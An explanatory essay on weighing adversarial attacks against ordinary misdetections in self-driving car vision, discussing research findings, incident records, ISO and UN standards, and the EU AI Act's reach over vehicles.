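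However, this result depends on the assumption that both kinds of error are equally harmful. If an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the hardened model in the 95% example could lose almost 48 points of accuracy and still break even. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model approves by mistake. An honest borrower may return the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. For cars, the ratio is probably much closer to one, because a crash caused by a sticker is about as bad as a crash in fog, unless the attacker has picked an especially dangerous place.

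Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building hardened models, but they make an exception for models installed on customers' devices, where attackers can take them apart. That exception covers models in cars, so their argument is less reassuring for carmakers than the paper's title suggests.

### One pattern, many cars

The argument for giving attacks more weight than ordinary errors is that attacks can spread. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so a pattern that fools one of them will probably fool the others. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried six altered stop signs on one commercial car; two worked in every run, and the other four never did. Someone who finds a pattern that works can publish it, and other attackers then only have to print it.

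Ordinary misses are scattered over many places and largely independent, so if they caused an average of ten unsafe events a year, most years would have between 4 and 16. Attacks could come in clusters. Suppose that each year there is a one in ten chance that people copy a published pattern onto 100 signs, and that each sign causes one unsafe event. The expected number is again ten a year, but on average nine years in ten have none and one has 100. A manufacturer that looked only at its own records would have a 35% chance of seeing no attacks in a decade, and could conclude that they do not matter although they cause half of the expected harm.

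Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it. He argues that the number of errors a model has matters less for security than how easily attackers can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. The gradient-sign attack, for example, produces an error almost every time on most undefended models, even though its images are a tiny share of all possible images. He considers it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

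Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, add that an attack on a car's vision rarely affects vision alone, because planning and control act on its output with little or no human oversight. "Rarely" is too strong for cars with separate tracking and planning, since no simulated car in the 2023 study ran the stop sign when the researchers used the original patches. The claim may be more accurate for end-to-end systems, whose driving collapsed in simulation when researchers altered every frame.

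The fleet argument also has limits. Most published sign attacks failed on cars from other manufacturers, so a single pattern is unlikely to work on every car. A software update can stop a pattern from working. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a model regularly for this reason, though a pattern that exploits something common to many networks might still work afterward.

### One problem or two

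Some researchers regard attacks and ordinary errors as one robustness problem, which would make the dispute over priorities less important. Their main evidence is the relation Ford found between a network's error rate on noisy images and the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example. If the relation holds, a manufacturer that reduces errors on noisy images also makes it harder to attack the network with small changes to an image.

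*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found a clear difference between adversarial examples and ordinary errors on an artificial image task with practically unlimited training data. The network's ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people would also find the images difficult. Adversarial examples existed almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. But restricting attacks to images that could have come from the task itself eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest resembled ordinary errors on hard images. Training with random noise had a similar effect.

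Whether attacks and ordinary errors are one problem depends on what the attacker can do. A computed perturbation creates an image that would not occur naturally on any street, and training on more street images may not help against it. An attacker limited to ordinary objects has to use errors that could also occur by accident.

Even then, reducing ordinary errors may not stop the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that got fewer than 1 in 100 million test examples wrong. Under the 3/n rule, it would take 300 million ordinary tests without an error to put a model's error rate below 1 in 100 million, and the attacker could still succeed nearly every time. A shared cause means that one improvement in training the detector may help with both problems, but a safety assessor still has to estimate the exposure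 to each separately.

### Attacks on record

The obvious way to estimate how often attacks happen is to count past ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

One study examined data from a security company's detector of phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small group of the others, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. This is good evidence that real attackers often succeed without computing their attacks. But the sample covers only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would miss a computed attack that made the detector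 confidently wrong.

Attackers target deployed vision systems when they can profit from it. Gilmer and colleagues mention spammers who put their text into images to get past filters, and pirates who crop a broadcast or film it from a television screen so that copyright software does not recognise it. These changes are large and obvious, but people who want to watch a pirated boxing match don't mind them. Someone who alters a stop sign earns nothing and risks prison. This lack of motive may explain the lack of attacks on cars at least as well as the technical difficulty does.

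Raff and colleagues reviewed attacks that others had described as "real-world", most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They checked whether each had happened outside academic research and with malicious intent, and often it had not. One of their eight cases is a printed hat patch meant to defeat face recognition. It worked much less well on models other than the one its makers had used, and a strange patch above the eyes draws attention to a wearer who wants to avoid it. The wrapped Toyota at Def Con and the altered signs tested on commercial cars were also demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often criminals try such attacks.

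A clean record is evidence that attacks are rare only if people recognise attacks when they happen. Suppose a manufacturer's cars go ten years without a recorded attack. If the rate of attacks is constant and every attack is recorded, the 3/n rule puts the rate below 0.3 a year, far below the break-even point of ten altered signs a year. If people recognise only one attack in 100, the upper limit is 30 a year, three times the break-even point. People could well miss that many, because complaints and crash reports seldom show what the camera recorded.

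At a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues asked their audience whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The scarcity of recorded attacks is a good reason not to spend most of a safety budget on defending against them, but it doesn't justify spending nothing, because the record would look much the same if a few attacks had gone unnoticed or if the first wave were still to come.

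### Separate rules for accidents and attacks

Manufacturers don't usually make this comparison in one place, because different rules cover accidents and attacks.

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault, such as a detector that works as designed but cannot see in fog |
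| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Attacks on a vehicle's systems, from design to the end of its life |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity as a condition for approving a vehicle for sale |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles |

The ISO standards are voluntary, though a manufacturer that ignores them may have trouble defending itself after a crash. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the European Union and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. It requires a manufacturer to run an approved system for managing cyber risks and to assess those risks for each type of vehicle.

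ISO 21448 is the main standard for natural misdetections. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard as covering performance limits and foreseeable misuse, which fits both the fog crashes and the drivers who trusted the software too much. For cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, the standard suggests that manufacturers set a numerical limit on risk for the whole vehicle and use it to derive limits for the components. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for being vague about how to do this. For example, a limit of ten unsafe events per billion passages could be met with 1 miss in 100,000 passages and a planner that acts unsafely after 1 in 1,000 misses, or with 1 miss in 10,000 passages and a planner that acts unsafely after 1 in 10,000 misses.

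The safety and security standards also rate risk in different terms. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies both to the same camera-based system. The safety analysis, from ISO 26262, rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability (how well a driver could prevent the harm). These correspond fairly closely to factors in the formula for expected harm. The security analysis, from ISO/SAE 21434, rates each threat by impact and feasibility (how easily an attacker could carry it out).

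The feasibility of an attack doesn't measure how often it happens. For example, knocking over a stop sign is highly feasible, but hardly anybody does it. A manufacturer that follows both standards gets a safety level for fog and a "high" or "medium" risk for stickers, and can't add or compare them without estimating how often attacks happen. The standards understandably leave out this estimate because nobody has good data for it, but whoever divides up the budget still makes one implicitly.

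According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses weaknesses in AI components, such as poor robustness and poor performance on unfamiliar inputs, and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. These measures can help against both fog and adversarial stickers, but recommending them doesn't establish how much to spend on protecting against each.

### An unfamiliar object placed on purpose

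Suppose somebody puts an inflatable figure in a lane because they know that a certain car's detector ignores such figures. Under ISO 21448, the safety team would treat the figure as an unfamiliar object and ask how often cars meet one. If the fleet drives 10 billion kilometres a year and meets a figure in its lane once every 100 million kilometres, it has 100 encounters a year, and the team may reasonably give priority to more common hazards such as fog. But one figure left for a day on a road that 10,000 of these cars use could cause up to 10,000 encounters, 100 times the fleet's accidental total for a year. The team's estimate leaves this out because ISO 21448 is not meant for deliberate attacks.

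The security team may also leave out the figure in the road, because UN Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. The camera works correctly and records a real object, but the detector never learned what the object is. Nobody has broken into the car, sent it false data or altered a sign, so a security engineer could argue that this is a performance limit and belongs to the safety team. Both teams can follow their own rules carefully and still omit the figure from their assessments.

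Pavlitska and colleagues list an attacker who deliberately puts a previously unseen object in front of a vehicle as a security threat, and rate the risk as high. They rate its feasibility as only medium because such objects are rare. Rarity reduces how often a car meets one by accident, which is the safety team's question. The security team needs to know how easily an attacker could get one, and an attacker can order an inflatable figure online. The rating mixes the two questions, which shows how easy they are to confuse even in an analysis designed to cover both. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that all their ratings rest on their own judgement instead of incident data.

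*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes that researchers usually treat adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, but argues that malicious signs and obstacles are part of a car's operating environment, so ISO 21448 also covers them. This seems the better way to deal with the inflatable figure, because the remedy, braking for any solid object in the lane, is a safety measure.

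The gap may matter more than the rarity of computed attacks suggests. The phishing data indicate that real attackers prefer inputs the model has never seen to inputs that must be computed. If attackers on the road behave the same way, they are more likely to use an unfamiliar object than an optimised sticker, and neither team is clearly responsible for handling that kind of attack.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

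Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes the same company responsible for guarding against both errors and attacks. According to the European Commission's summary of the article, AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk should be resilient to errors and faults, and their makers should take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The Act describes these as inputs designed to make a model err. An object that somebody chose because the detector ignores it would arguably count as one, but even if it did not, the duty to be resilient to errors would still apply.

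However, Article 15 does not bind carmakers directly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* states that the Act treats many components of automated driving as high-risk, but this label has few direct consequences for cars. Under *Article 2* of the Act, only a few of its provisions apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Section B of Annex I, and Article 15 is not one of them. Section B includes the EU's regulation on approving motor vehicles, listed as item 19 of *Annex I*.

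The Act's high-risk requirements can affect cars indirectly. Under *Article 109*, the Commission must take them "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules for vehicle approval that concern AI safety components. That provision has applied since 27 July 2026 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Taking a requirement into account is weaker than meeting it, and the effect on detectors will depend on the rules the Commission writes.

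The amending regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its introduction, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but systems meant only for assistance, automation or convenience do not qualify. Emergency braking clearly has a safety function. A manufacturer could argue that cruise control is only a convenience, even though there have been nearly 26,000 reports of phantom braking in Teslas involving cruise control and related features. A regulator might answer that a feature that can brake hard on a motorway also affects safety.

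The same regulation postponed the dates for systems that Article 15 does bind. The article's requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include identifying people remotely by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. In general, a system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A hospital could therefore keep using an older model that reads scans without Article 15 ever applying to it. However, public authorities' systems have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
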